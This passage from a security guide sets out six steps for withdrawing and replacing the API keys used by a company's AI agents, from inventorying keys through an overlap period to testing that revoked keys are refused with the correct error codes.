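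The maintainers can't use the policy to deprecate API keys, because the authorization rules have never defined them. So each service has to withdraw its own keys, and each customer has to revoke the ones it holds.

### Six steps for withdrawing a key

NIST distinguishes between deprecating a method and removing it, and that distinction also suits API keys. The main thing an agent's owner needs to add is a firm date for moving from deprecation to removal. The steps below apply this approach to the company with 60 agents.

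1. List the keys and their owners. Start with the service's own list of valid keys, because a search of configuration files finds only the keys that someone left there. Record who is responsible for each key, which programs use it, what it permits and when a program last used it. Suppose the service lists 71 keys for the company's 60 agents. The other 11 might belong to old tests, or to a monthly report that nobody thought of as an agent. The list is incomplete if the service later accepts a key that isn't on it. This can happen when a team has opened a second account, for example.

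2. Issue the replacements, one for each agent, and stop creating keys of the old kind. Some programs quietly fall back on the old key when the new credential fails, so everything appears to work. To check for this, disable one agent's new credential for a few minutes. The agent should stop, and if it carries on, it still has another way in. A program may also use its old key to fetch the new tokens. With one-hour tokens, the old key would then show up in the authorization server's log about 24 times a day. A rise in the number of valid old keys shows that someone is still creating them.

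3. Accept both credentials for a fixed period, and announce the last day at the start. The period should cover the longest gap between an agent's normal runs. A billing agent that works all day might need a week, while one that prepares quarterly tax returns needs more than three months. A thief can use the old keys throughout, so it is worth narrowing their scopes and lowering their spending caps at once. This step usually fails because the date keeps moving. The sign is a series of extensions while the number of old keys in use hardly falls. Anyone who asks for more time should have to name the program that needs it, so that staff can withdraw the other keys on schedule. If someone may already have copied a key, revoke it immediately and accept the interruption.

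4. Watch for remaining use of each old key, in the service's own records where possible. If a key is still active after its only agent has moved, either someone forgot a program or a thief has a copy. Before the move, both would have looked like the agent's ordinary traffic, so the overlap can expose a theft that nobody had noticed. If staff can't trace the requests quickly, they should treat them as theft. A quiet log can also mislead. It may cover only one of the routes to the service, or it may not record which credential a program used. To find out, send a harmless request with a known old key by each route, and check that every request appears.

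5. Refuse the old keys at the service. Deleting them from the agents' files isn't enough, because any other copy will still work. LiteLLM made a similar mistake when it took down a published file but left the key inside it active. A rehearsal helps here. If the service allows a temporary block, staff can refuse the old keys for an hour on a working day, a week or two before the deadline. Forgotten programs will then fail while people are there to fix them. After the real cut-off, the main danger is that someone restores the old keys during an outage and forgets to revoke them again. The service's record of changes should show this, and so should the final test if staff repeat it.

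6. Test the refusal by sending a harmless request with a revoked key. Try every address at which the service accepts requests, including older versions of the API, backup servers and gateways. The error code matters. Model Context Protocol requires a server that supports authorization to answer an invalid or expired token with code 401. Code 403 means that the token lacks permission for that action, so the server may still be accepting the token itself. Then send the same request with a current credential, which should succeed. If it also fails, the test may be faulty and the first refusal proves nothing. Repeat the test a few hours later, since some servers remember a successful check for a while, and again after every upgrade or restored backup, either of which might bring back old settings.

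If another company runs the service, the agents' owner can revoke its own keys but can't make the service stop accepting API keys altogether, so an employee could create a new one the next day. The owner should find out who has permission to create keys and whether an administrator can turn off key creation. If a service accepts only API keys, the owner can still use the same six steps to give each agent its own key with narrower access, replacing an old key that opens the whole account.
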